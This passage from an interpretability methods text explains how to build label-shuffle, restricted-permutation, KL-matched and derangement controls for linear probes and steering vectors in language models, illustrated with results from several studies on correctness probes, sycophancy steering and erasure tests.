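Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, combined a control task with a restricted shuffle. Two language models answered questions from 25 tasks by chain of thought, writing out reasoning steps before the answer. The researchers then copied each hidden state from the chain into a separate run in which the model had to answer directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't, and trained linear probes to predict this label. States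 early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might only be estimating a state's position in the chain.

The origin control adapts Hewitt and Liang's method by assigning random labels to positions instead of words, so all states at the same position receive the same label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves each position's real success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes there.

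For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 in the origin control and 0.552 in the within-position control. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. The origin control shows that the probes can read position from the hidden states. The more relevant within-position control shows that this ability explains little of their success on the real labels. Qwen's probe failed on one task, which was about judging causes. Its AUROC there was 0.524, below its origin control and only 0.042 above its within-position control.

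The within-position shuffle does not control for question difficulty. Some chains contain many recovering states, and a probe that recognised easy questions would score above this control. A shuffle cannot hold both question and position fixed, because each question has only one state at each position and no label could move. Shuffling labels among neighbouring positions within a question would be a workable compromise. The control probes also reused the regularisation chosen for the real labels, which may have lowered their scores slightly.

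The same study has a good example of a grouped shuffle. LLaMA's probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type, such as two logical tasks (average AUROC 0.71), than between tasks of different types (0.65). The 600 pairs in this comparison are not independent because they all come from the same 25 tasks, so Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the reasoning types among the tasks instead of among the pairs. None of 100,000 shuffles gave a difference as large as the observed one.

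### Shuffling whole sequences of labels

When each label in a sequence depends on the previous one, shuffling labels individually destroys their order as well as their link to the input. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, encountered this problem with small models that read strings of symbols and tracked a quantity at every position. In one task, the symbols were brackets and the quantity was the nesting depth, the number of brackets still open. Depth changes by one at each step, so its likely values depend on the position and the previous label. Jiang shuffled complete label sequences among the strings, which preserves both dependencies.

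With eleven possible depths, uniform guessing would be right 9 percent of the time, but guessing from position alone can reach 24.2 percent. The control probes averaged between 24.15 and 24.32 percent, while probes with the real labels reached 100 percent, far more than position can explain. The same was true in Jiang's weakest case, on a different task, where the real probe scored 93.8 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for position alone.

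A linear probe can still compute depth from the contents of the string. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so any hidden state that retains the two counts is enough. The shuffle can't detect this, because giving a string another string's labels also breaks the link between those labels and its own bracket counts.

Jiang handled a similar problem by matching the test data. The label was the type of the innermost bracket still open, and symbol counts alone predicted it with 75.5 percent accuracy. Jiang built a test set matched on these counts and on the last four symbols, so that neither cue could predict the label with more than 50 percent accuracy. On this set, probes at the third of four layers scored 96.1 percent on Transformer models trained to track bracket type and 54.3 percent on models trained to track depth. Matching removes the confound from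 the test, whereas a restricted shuffle only measures how much the confound could contribute.

### Shuffling within matched bins

Properties such as word frequency vary continuously, so few examples share the same value. Researchers can instead sort examples into bins of similar values and shuffle the labels within each bin. *Learning to Read Out* applies this method to the unembedding matrix, which converts the final hidden state into scores for the next token. The matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the paper trains linear probes on these vectors to identify 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals.

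Frequency, length, vector norm and similar properties predicted some categories well early in training, so an unrestricted shuffle would have been too easy to beat. The stricter test shuffled labels only within bins matched on these properties. About two of the 35 categories would be expected to score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled results by chance. By training step 512, 33 had done so, and by step 1,000 all 35 had.

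Tokens in the same bin still differ slightly in frequency or length, and a probe can gain a little from those differences. Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer labels to exchange. Bins also don't control for properties that the researcher didn't include. For example, "dog" and "Dog" can be split between the training and test data. Keeping such variants together lowered the median accuracy at the end of training from 0.874 to 0.841.

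### Correctness and the model's own judgement

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined directions that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Models usually judge their own correct answers to be correct, so such a direction might reflect the model's judgement instead of the answer's actual correctness.

Four models answered maths questions and questions about film casts. Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer to each question and recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept only pairs in which both judgements were confident. This gave four types of answer.

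| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

Comparing types A and D can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both explanations predict a higher score for A. Types B and C form the conflict set, where a correctness direction should rank B above C and a self-judgement direction should do the reverse.

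Lu fitted an ordinary difference in means between correct and wrong answers in one subject, without using the self-judgements, and tested it on the other subject's conflict set. The direction ranked C above B in all eight transfers (four models, each from maths to films and from films to maths), with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The direction was fitted to correctness, but it followed the model's judgement when the judgement and correctness disagreed.

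Lu then tried to separate the two influences. If μ_A is the average hidden state of type A, and so on, the two directions are:

- self-judgement: [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]/2
- correctness: [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]/2

The self-judgement direction is computed from answers that differ in self-judgement but agree in correctness, and the correctness direction from the reverse. After transfer, the self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441, all below the chance level of 0.5. Lu summarised each transfer by subtracting the correctness AUROC from the self-judgement AUROC. For the model OLMo-3-7B, transfer from maths to films gave 0.928 − 0.167 = 0.761.

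For the label-shuffle null, Lu permuted both sets of labels in the source data 100 times, rebuilt the two directions each time and tested them on the unchanged conflict set. In the OLMo example, the null mean was −0.009, and 95 percent of the shuffled values lay between −0.147 and 0.141. No shuffle matched the real value in any of the eight transfers, so p was 1/101 for each.

This result shows that the difference depends on the source labels. The composition of the conflict set and the method of building directions can't produce it, because the shuffle preserved both. But the shuffle broke the labels' links with correctness and self-judgement at the same time, so it can't show which of them matters. The evidence for that comes from the conflict set, where correctness and self-judgement predict opposite rankings.

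The figure of 0.761 doesn't show that the model has two distinct directions either. An AUROC of 0.167 for ranking B above C is equivalent to one of 0.833 for ranking C above B, so both directions put the answers in the same order. A single direction with an AUROC of 0.88 for self-judgement, used in both roles, would give 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

A restricted shuffle, which shuffles the correctness labels separately within the endorsed answers and within the rejected ones, could test the self-judgement explanation more directly. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the model endorses and q₀ the share of wrong answers it endorses. The average difference in means over these shuffles is (q₁ − q₀)(μ_endorsed − μ_rejected), a weakened self-judgement direction. In OLMo-3-7B's film answers, q₁ was 0.74 and q₀ was 0.23, so about half of the self-judgement difference would remain. These shuffles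 would probably also rank C above B, which would show that the link with self-judgement is enough to produce the observed ranking.

Self-judgement has its own confounds. When Lu removed the part of each score that answer probability and length could predict, all eight differences stayed positive, though the difference for OLMo-3-7B from films to maths fell from 0.334 to 0.180. In that conflict set, answer probability alone predicted self-judgement with an AUROC of 0.768. Lu also notes that a model may endorse an answer because it is familiar or fluent, whether or not it is correct.

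The directions may still contain some information about correctness. When Lu analysed all four types together, correct answers still scored higher on average along the transferred correctness direction after accounting for self-judgement, although self-judgement had the larger effect in every transfer. Within maths, Llama-3.1-8B's correctness direction also ranked B above C, with an AUROC of 0.693. The conflict set contains only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, so it can't show how often the two signals disagree in ordinary use.

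### Choosing what to keep

To choose which structure to keep, the researcher first lists as rival explanations any properties, other than the concept itself, that differ between positive and negative examples and that the hidden states might encode. The researcher then shuffles labels only among examples that match on all of these properties.

The drawback of keeping part of the structure is that fewer labellings are possible. Suppose the eight toy statements cover two topics, and each topic has a short true statement, a short false one, a long true one and a long false one.

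| What the shuffle keeps | Possible labellings | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| Number of true and false statements | 70 | 0.014 |
| Number within each topic | 36 | 0.028 |
| Number within each topic and length | 16 | 0.0625 |
| Number within each topic, length and answer word | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, every "Yes" follows a true statement and every "No" follows a false one, so the shuffle cannot change any labels. A shuffle can hold a rival fixed only if some examples with the same value of that rival have different labels. Otherwise the researcher needs new cases, such as Lu's conflict set or questions reworded so that "No" is the correct answer when the statement is true.

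Some properties that look like rival explanations are part of what the researcher wants to detect. If a model endorses an answer because it represents the answer as correct, shuffling labels within endorsed answers leaves part of the signal in the null distribution. The real result may then not stand out, even though the model represents correctness. It is safest to hold fixed only properties that can vary independently of the concept, such as length or topic, and to report a separate analysis for doubtful cases.

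A paper should state what structure the shuffle preserved and which alternative explanations it did not control for. For a truth probe, this could read: "The probe scored higher than all 1,000 shuffles of the labels within groups matched on topic and length. The shuffles did not control for the answer word or the probability of the text."

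## Steering with directions built from shuffled labels

Adding a direction may change a model's behaviour, but so might adding many other vectors of similar strength. Researchers therefore also steer with control directions, built from the same examples with randomised labels, to measure how much of the effect depends on the labels.

1. Keep the examples, the layer and the method, which is usually a difference in means.
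2. Randomise the labels. Shuffle them freely if the examples are unpaired. If they form pairs, toss a coin for each pair to decide which member counts as positive.
3. Rebuild the direction.
4. Rescale it so that the intervention is as strong as the original one.
5. Steer on the same test prompts and record the effect with its sign.
6. Repeat many times and compute the p-value as for a probe, with the steering effect in place of the probe's score.

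Reversing a pair turns its difference dᵢ into −dᵢ, so Luo and colleagues call the resulting vectors sign-randomised directions. They resemble the original direction more closely than freely shuffled ones do, because the topic that the two members of a pair share still cancels.

A single control direction isn't enough, because it can't show how much random directions usually change the result. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story writing, used only one random direction. It lowered the rate of "social" events by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and by 7.8 points at a higher one, though the real direction had much larger effects.

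### Matching the size of the intervention

The simplest way to match strength is to give every vector the same length. But equally long vectors may have very different effects on a model, depending on their direction. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that length matching makes random controls too weak. Most random directions miss the features that the model uses, so at equal length they disturb its output less, which makes the real direction look more distinctive than it is.

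It is better to match the disturbance itself. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much steering changes the probabilities of the next token. For a small push of c times the direction v, Luo and colleagues use the approximation

KL ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to a push in each direction. Matching length fixes c and the length of v but leaves vᵀFv free. Suppose that this quantity is 4 for the real direction and 1 for a random one of the same length. At equal c, the random direction causes a quarter of the disturbance. Equal disturbance requires twice the c, which roughly doubles the random direction's effect on behaviour as well. A real direction that looked three times as effective is then only one and a half times as effective.

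Researchers should measure the disturbance on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, because matching it on the test prompts would partly equalise the effect they want to compare. Luo and colleagues adjusted c for each direction, without looking at the behaviour scores, until the average KL over 16 tokens on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11.

Whether two interventions agree can depend on how their strengths are matched. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compared two versions of an intervention that makes a model switch between "is" and "are". On 304 inputs to a Llama model, the reference version produced 175 switches. When the other version was matched to it by length, it lost 11 of these switches and gained one elsewhere. When they were matched by KL, the two versions made the same decision on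 every input. However, KL was measured on the test inputs, so some of this agreement follows from the matching. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave closer agreement than matching by KL.

### Shuffled directions in the toy dataset

If we shuffle the labels in the toy dataset and recompute the difference in means, we get (k − 2)·(1, g), where (1, g) is the state of a true statement and k is the number of true statements that keep their label. Rescaling removes the magnitude of k − 2 but keeps its sign.

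| True statements that keep their label (k) | Labellings | Direction after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 17 | The original |
| 2 | 36 | None (the vector is zero) |
| 0 or 1 | 17 | The exact opposite |

Therefore, 34 of the 70 labellings give a direction on the same line as the original. If steering with (1, g) has effect E, 17 labellings produce E, 17 produce roughly −E, and 36 have no effect. The p-value is 17/70, or 0.24, as it was for the refitted probes scored on true labels. Reversing pairs gives a similar result. Of the 16 ways to reverse four pairs, six give a zero vector, five give the original direction, and five give its opposite.

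Comparing the vectors without rescaling them would be unfair, since a shorter vector naturally has less effect. Only the original labelling would give a full-length vector in the original direction, and p would be 1/70 if the effect grows with length.

### Why more pairs do not help

Real pair differences usually share a component, though they don't all lie on one line. A control direction's retained alignment is its cosine with the real direction. Luo and colleagues derive a simple formula for the typical size of this cosine.

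Let n be the number of pairs, d̄ the average of the differences dᵢ, and u = d̄/‖d̄‖ the real direction with length one. The projection of each difference on the real direction is pᵢ = dᵢ·u. A sign-randomised direction is

v_shuf = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ,

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ. The average of this component over all coin tosses is zero, and because the tosses are independent, its variance is (1/n²) Σ pᵢ². The standard deviation is therefore the root mean square of the projections divided by √n.

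The same argument gives the length of the whole vector. In the expansion of ‖v_shuf‖², the terms that combine two different pairs average to zero, so the mean squared length is (1/n²) Σ ‖dᵢ‖². The typical length is the square root of this, which equals the root mean square of the ‖dᵢ‖ divided by √n.

The cosine is the component along u divided by the length, so √n cancels. The standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

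A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where rms stands for root mean square. Using four times as many pairs halves the part of the shuffled vector that points along the real direction, but it also halves the rest of the vector. Rescaling then enlarges both parts equally.

A depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference. In the toy data, all of it does, so A = 1. If each difference consisted of a shared part and an unrelated perpendicular part three times as long, A would be 1/√10, or 0.32. A confound raises A just as the concept does, for example when every positive example ends in "No" and every negative one in "Yes".

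Shuffling gives the pair differences random signs, so even differences that point the same way cancel, and the resulting vector is short before rescaling. Braun's work on unreliable steering vectors describes the same cancellation with real labels. The datasets had pair differences of similar length, but their average vectors differed widely in length because the differences agreed more in some datasets than in others.

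The formula is an approximation, because the length of v_shuf varies between shuffles. Luo and colleagues checked it on 21 combinations of dataset and layer from two related series of Qwen models, simulating 4,000 sign-randomised directions for each. The values of A ranged from 0.42 to 0.98 and the measured standard deviations from 0.44 to 0.92, with a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.075. A and the cosines can be computed from stored hidden states without running the model again.

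### An audit of 960 control directions

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues tested a direction against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They built the direction from 128 pairs at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They measured behaviour by the gap between the model's scores (logits) for two possible answers. Adding the direction moved this gap the intended way by an average of 4.232.

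They compared this effect with three families of 320 control directions, all matched for KL on neutral prompts. The first family was fully random, the second was random within the eight dimensions where the hidden states vary most, and the third was sign-randomised.

| Family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws at least as strong as the real direction | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
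|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.349 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Eight main dimensions | 3.841 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.115 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The p-values are corrected for three comparisons, and the threshold was 0.01. The real direction passed against the first two families but failed against the sign-randomised one. An earlier attempt with 100 draws per family could not have passed, because its smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

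The four sign-randomised directions that beat the real one were similar to the direction they were meant to test, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80. A was 0.606 in this dataset, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Within the sign-randomised family, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

The next table groups control directions from all three families by their cosine with the real direction.

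| Average cosine | Number of directions | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | +1.09 | +26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | +1.23 | +29% |
| +0.12 | 53 | +2.31 | +54% |
| +0.30 | 82 | +3.07 | +73% |
| +0.49 | 63 | +3.60 | +85% |
| +0.69 | 55 | +3.84 | +91% |
| +0.90 | 26 | +4.13 | +97% |

Directions perpendicular to the real one still produced more than a quarter of its effect of 4.232, so part of that effect doesn't depend on the specific direction. The effect rises steeply as cosine similarity to the real direction increases, then levels off. A direction with a cosine of only 0.3 produced 73 percent of the full effect, so outperforming random directions doesn't show that the real direction is the right one.

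At a cosine of −0.12, the average effect was still positive, because the general push from any disturbance outweighed the slight opposition. The average became clearly negative only for directions more strongly opposed to the original, so the negative rows do not mirror the positive ones. Some shuffled directions can be expected to have a negative effect, since about half of all sign-randomised directions have a negative cosine with the original, and the strongly opposed ones should reverse the behaviour.

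Luo and colleagues didn't plan the cosine analysis in advance, and the effects are for one behaviour at one layer of one model. The rows also mix families of directions that differ in more than alignment. But the correlation is strong within the sign-randomised family, where all the directions are built the same way, which suggests that alignment explains most of the differences in effect.

### Why the near copies belong in the p-value

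The p-value is valid only if it counts every draw, including the four aligned directions. If the labels had no connection to the hidden states, each pair's difference would be as likely to be dᵢ as −dᵢ. The real direction would then be one more draw from the sign-randomised family, and directions close to any given draw would appear at the rate that random sign flips produce them. Discarding the four aligned directions as faulty controls would leave no draws at least as strong as the real one.

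In the toy data, discarding shuffles whose directions resemble the tested one can make meaningless labels look significant. Suppose a researcher assigns the eight labels at random, and steering along (1, g) happens to raise the behaviour score. Of the 70 possible assignments, 17 give the direction (1, g) after rescaling. If the researcher gets one of these and discards every shuffle whose direction has a cosine above 0.5 with it, the 53 remaining shuffles all have a weaker effect, and p is 1/54, or 0.019. Meaningless labels would get this p-value 24 percent of the time.

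Statisticians have studied a similar shortcut, called balanced permutations, in which the analyst uses only the relabellings that move exactly half of each group. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that these relabellings don't form a group in the algebraic sense, which standard permutation tests rely on. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) cites numerical examples in which balanced permutations produce too many false positives. It also gives a more general condition, which is that the possible labellings must be divided into fixed sets and each labelling compared with the set it belongs to. Discarding relabellings that resemble the real one breaks this condition, because the comparison set then depends on which labelling was real. Restricted sets can still be used with the correction in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022), which measures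 each relabelling relative to one drawn at random from the set.

Retained alignment reduces the test's power to detect a real effect. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, 4.7 percent of the sign-randomised directions had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the real direction, and these averaged 97 percent of its effect. To reach a p-value below 0.01, the real direction had to have a larger effect than nearly all of these near copies. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the direction is unspecific, although passing it would have been strong evidence that the exact labels matter.

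The p-value still depends on exchangeability. *Consistency of invariance-based randomization tests* (2021) proves that randomly reversing signs gives a valid test if the noise in each observation is equally likely to point either way. That is hard to assume for the sycophancy data, because the preferred answer in every pair began with "No" and the other with "Yes". The differences would point consistently one way even if the model represented nothing about sycophancy. A small p-value would show that the consistent pairing matters, but this could be due to the answer word rather than sycophancy.

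### Checking that the test can succeed

Luo and colleagues ran positive controls, steering tests that should succeed, to check that their criteria could be met. One direction made the model continue English text in French, and in a harder test, another made its output less toxic. Each had to beat 999 directions from each family on two measures, the average effect and roughly the fifth percentile of effects across 512 test items. The second measure shows whether steering badly backfires on some prompts.

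The French direction passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The detoxifying direction passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three results still passed under a check that allowed a slight departure from exchangeability. The original sycophancy direction had failed the second measure against all three families. On at least seven of its 128 test items, it moved the score the wrong way by 1.5 or more.

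These positive controls used an easier family of shuffled directions than the sycophancy audit did. Each shuffle reversed exactly eight of every 16 pairs, so anything that all the pairs share cancels completely. With the toy pairs, every such direction would be a zero vector. Balancing the reversals removes most of the retained alignment when pairs agree, but it also excludes the real labelling from the comparison set, as balanced permutations do. The passes show that a direction can meet the criteria, but not that one can do so against the more closely aligned family in the audit.

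Implanted directions give a better idea of the audit's sensitivity. Luo and colleagues computed the direction in which the sycophancy score rises fastest, then built vectors that had a chosen cosine t to it and were otherwise random. They matched all of these vectors for KL, as they did the other directions.

| Cosine with the direction of fastest increase (t) | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.70 |
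| 0.05 | 2.50 |
| 0.10 | 3.42 |
| 0.15 | 3.94 |
| 0.20 | 4.27 |

Only the vectors with t = 0.20 reliably beat the 95th percentile of all three control families. The real direction had a cosine of 0.154, so the test would have missed a vector with about the same alignment and a known influence on the behaviour. Against random directions alone, a cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 would have been enough for detection, even at the main audit's stricter threshold. This calibration covers only the average effect. Luo and colleagues didn't measure the fifth-percentile test's sensitivity, so failing it is even weaker evidence that a direction doesn't work.

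### Scrambled labels in an erasure test

Shuffled labels can also cast doubt on a result that would have passed a random control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The study tested whether this information still influenced the models when they later explained their answers.

The study fitted a direction v, with length one, for the difference between naming one option and naming another. It then erased v from the hidden state h by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. The effect is the resulting change in the first word's probabilities, as a percentage of the change from rewriting the prompt so that the expert names the other option.

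In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation between prompts that named different options. Erasing them had a small effect, 0.28 percent, but it was clearly above zero. Erasing random directions with the same statistical spread as the hidden states had effects between −0.03 and −0.10 percent. The fitted directions had a larger effect in all three runs, so this control alone would have suggested that the effect was specific to them.

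Directions fitted after shuffling the option labels separately for each item reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. This failed the study's criterion, which was that the upper end of the confidence interval for this share be below 50 percent.

The scrambled directions' remaining alignment with the real direction probably explains part of the result. The questions had at most seven options, so the true differences between options span at most six dimensions. Scrambled directions combine the same differences, so they must also lie mostly in those six dimensions. If they were spread evenly there, their typical cosine with the real direction would be about 1/√6, or 0.41, while random directions in the full space would have cosines near 0. Erasing any direction in this small space may also affect the explanation, whichever option it represents. In either case, the effect is not specific to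 the option the expert named.

The study also measured how much each erasure changed the hidden state. All the vectors had length one, but erasing v from a hidden state h changes h by |h·v|, which varies between directions. The typical edit for scrambled directions was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as for real ones, so edit size can't explain why the scrambled directions did so well. Edits for random directions were about 1.9 times as large as for real ones, which makes the comparison with random directions less fair than it seemed.

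In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, one result passed when the intervention replaced the component along v with its value under the other expert opinion. But the real directions changed the hidden state about three times as much as the scrambled ones and about twelve times as much as the random ones, so the pass may reflect the size of the edit rather than what the direction represents.

### Shuffled directions with almost no average effect

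*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Raj steered four chat models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and looked for the strongest steering that kept losses on general benchmarks within a set limit. This produced 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. For each combination, Raj built 20 directions from randomly reversed pairs and scaled them to the length of the real direction.

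The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for the shuffled ones. The last two columns of the table below give the share of combinations in which the real direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls.

| Model | Average gain, real | Average gain, shuffled | Real beats shuffled | Real beats random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
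| Llama 2 7B | 0.168 | 0.002 | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 | 0.003 | 53.1% | 90.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.163 | 0.009 | 70.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.081 | −0.011 | 79.2% | 100% |

The shuffled directions had almost no effect on average, but the last two columns indicate that individual ones often had large effects that cancelled out. Over all models, the real direction failed to beat the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled ones in 30 of 109 combinations. In each of these 30, at least one of only 20 shuffled directions did at least as well as the real one. The real direction failed to beat the same percentile of random directions of equal length in only four combinations.

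This cancellation is expected under retained alignment. A sign-randomised direction is as likely to point against the original as along it, so positive and negative effects cancel. In the toy data, the average effect over all 70 labellings is zero, even though 34 of them have the full positive or negative effect. An average near zero shows that the labels determine which way the direction points, but it doesn't show that shuffled directions have no effect.

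Raj's measure of gains would also hide a general effect of disturbance like the one Luo and colleagues found. Raj steered towards and away from each behaviour and counted a change as a gain if it went the intended way. If every disturbance made a model slightly less sycophantic, that would count as a gain when steering away from sycophancy and a loss when steering towards it. Luo and colleagues compared control directions for steering one way only, so the general effect stayed visible, with random directions averaging 1.12.

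Effects don't cancel this way in the erasure test, because v appears twice in (h·v)v and erasing −v gives the same result as erasing v. A scrambled direction exactly opposite to the real one therefore reproduces the whole effect instead of reversing it, and averaging over many such directions can't bring the result to zero.

Some of the disagreement may still be real. A varied widely even within the Qwen models that Luo and colleagues examined, so shuffled directions may retain less alignment for some of Raj's behaviours. Near copies of a direction also have little effect when the original has little. When Luo and colleagues repeated their audit on 1,024 new items from a fact-checking dataset, the 95th percentile for sign-randomised directions was 0.39 higher than for random ones in Qwen3-14B, about equal in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.60 lower in Gemma-3-27B. In Gemma, the real direction moved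 the score the wrong way.

Raj's 2,180 shuffled directions could largely settle whether retained alignment explains the spread in their effects. If it does, plotting each direction's effect against its cosine with the real direction should give a rising curve, with strong effects at both ends and an average near zero. A flat curve would mean that something other than alignment made some shuffled directions as effective as the real ones.

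## Derangements: giving every item the wrong partner

Some claims are about a match between particular items, such as a vector and the prompt that produced it, or a concept and its name. A control for such a claim keeps all the items but gives each one the wrong partner. An ordinary shuffle may give some items their own partner back, and these correct pairs add part of the real effect to the control. A derangement is a permutation that leaves no item in its original place, so it prevents this.

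### How often a shuffle leaves items in place

In a random permutation of n items, each item stays in place with probability 1/n, so on average exactly one does, whatever n is. The number of derangements is

n! · (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/n!),

and the sum in brackets quickly approaches 1/e, or 0.37. About 37 percent of shuffles therefore leave nothing in place.

Suppose a researcher has four concept vectors, and each raises the probability of only its own concept's name. The researcher permutes the names among the vectors and counts how many vectors raise the probability of the name now assigned to them.

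| Vectors that keep their own name | Permutations | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 1 | 8 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 100% |

If wrong pairs have no effect, shuffling the names of four vectors still retains 25 percent of the real effect on average over all 24 permutations, because some permutations leave vectors with their own names. The nine derangements, in which every vector gets a wrong name, retain none. With 100 vectors, an ordinary shuffle would retain only 1 percent on average, so excluding correct pairs matters most in small sets.

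### Why the expected correlation is negative

Derangements have a cost, which is that the new values correlate slightly negatively with the old ones. Let yᵢ be the value of item i minus the average of all n values. These deviations add up to zero, so the deviations of the other n − 1 items add up to −yᵢ. Under a random derangement, each of the other items is equally likely to be the new partner of item i, so the partner's expected deviation is −yᵢ/(n − 1). Multiplying by yᵢ and adding over all items gives −Σyᵢ²/(n − 1). The correlation divides this by Σyᵢ², which leaves

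expected correlation = −1/(n − 1).

The expected correlation under a derangement is −0.01 for 100 items, −0.14 for eight and −0.33 for four. For two items it is −1, because the only derangement swaps them. An ordinary shuffle has an expected correlation of exactly zero, because it can leave items in place, and these offset the negative correlation from the items that move.

The bias is hard to see in one draw. The correlation after an ordinary shuffle has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.10 for 100 items and 0.38 for 8. But averaging over many derangements removes this noise and leaves the bias.

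The same result holds for vectors. If n vectors of equal length add up to zero, the average cosine between any one of them and the others is −1/(n − 1). Vectors add up to zero whenever the researcher subtracts their mean from each, and sometimes because of how they are constructed.

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used vectors that were each the difference between a model's hidden states under two of three operations on a sequence: moving to the next item, moving to the previous item and reflecting the sequence. Three operations give six ordered differences. As one control, Shan replaced the difference being tested with another of the six, rescaled to the same length.

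The six differences add up to zero because they form three pairs of opposites. One of the five possible replacements for a vector is therefore its exact opposite. If the three hidden states are equally far apart, the other four replacements have cosines of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 with the original vector. The average over all five is −0.2, or −1/(6 − 1). A replacement chosen uniformly at random from the five would push slightly the wrong way on average, exaggerating the gap between the real vector and the control. Random directions don't have this bias, and Shan compared the real vector with those too.

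### Deranging the names of classes

With two classes, the only derangement of their names is the swap. This recodes the labels only for scoring, so an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A and a perfect direction must score 0.

With k classes of equal size, a perfect probe also scores 0 against deranged names, and not the chance level of 1/k. Suppose that a probe has accuracy a and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes. Its accuracy against the deranged names is then

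(1 − a)/(k − 1).

With four classes and an accuracy of 65 percent, roughly what Kong and Li's probes achieved, this gives a deranged score of 12 percent, well below the chance level of 25 percent. A probe that guesses at random scores 25 percent with either set of names. More accurate probes have deranged scores further below chance, so a researcher who expects the control to score about 25 percent would mistake a sound result for an anomaly.

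Deranging the labels of individual examples has a much weaker effect, because an example can receive the label of another example from its own class. In the toy dataset, each statement shares its label with three of the other seven, so a perfect direction would have an average accuracy of 3/7, or 43 percent, against the deranged labels.

A derangement can be useful when a rival explanation predicts that the model will score zero. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to a model's hidden state at one of ten labelled words and asked the model to name the label of the affected word, or to answer "none". A model might go by the usual order of the labels and answer "C" for the third word, whatever label the prompt shows there. With deranged labels, this habit would always be wrong, while guessing evenly among the positions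 would be right 10 percent of the time. After an ordinary shuffle, the habit would also be right 10 percent of the time on average, so average accuracy would not distinguish it from guessing.

For a control that replaced words in the prompt instead of adding a vector, Zou and colleagues specify one fixed derangement for each set of ten words. For the main test, they say only that the shuffled labels were in random order. The table averages their main results over three types of label (digits, letters and number words).

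| Model | Correct position, usual order | Correct position, shuffled | Correct "none", usual order | Correct "none", shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 50.4% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.6% | 31.0% | 86.7% | 38.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.9% | 53.0% | 96.7% | 78.9% |

All the shuffled position scores are far above 10 percent, so the models were not relying only on the usual order. The drops don't measure how much they relied on that order, because shuffling the labels also changed how readily they reported a position. LLaMA reported a position in most of the runs where nothing had changed.

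### Why derangements alone do not give an exact p-value

A permutation test's p-value counts the real result as one more draw from the same pool as the shuffled ones. Derangements violate this assumption because the real pairing is never among its own derangements, and a different real pairing would have a different set of them.

Suppose each of the four concept vectors still raises one of the four names, but the researcher has matched vectors and names at random. All four matches are right by luck with probability 1/24, or 4.2 percent. When they are, every derangement scores zero, so comparing the real result with 1,000 random derangements gives p = 1/1001. Random matching would therefore reach a p-value of 0.001 about 40 times as often as it should. Only nine derangements exist, so most of the 1,000 draws are repeats. Using all 24 permutations gives the correct p-value of 1/24.

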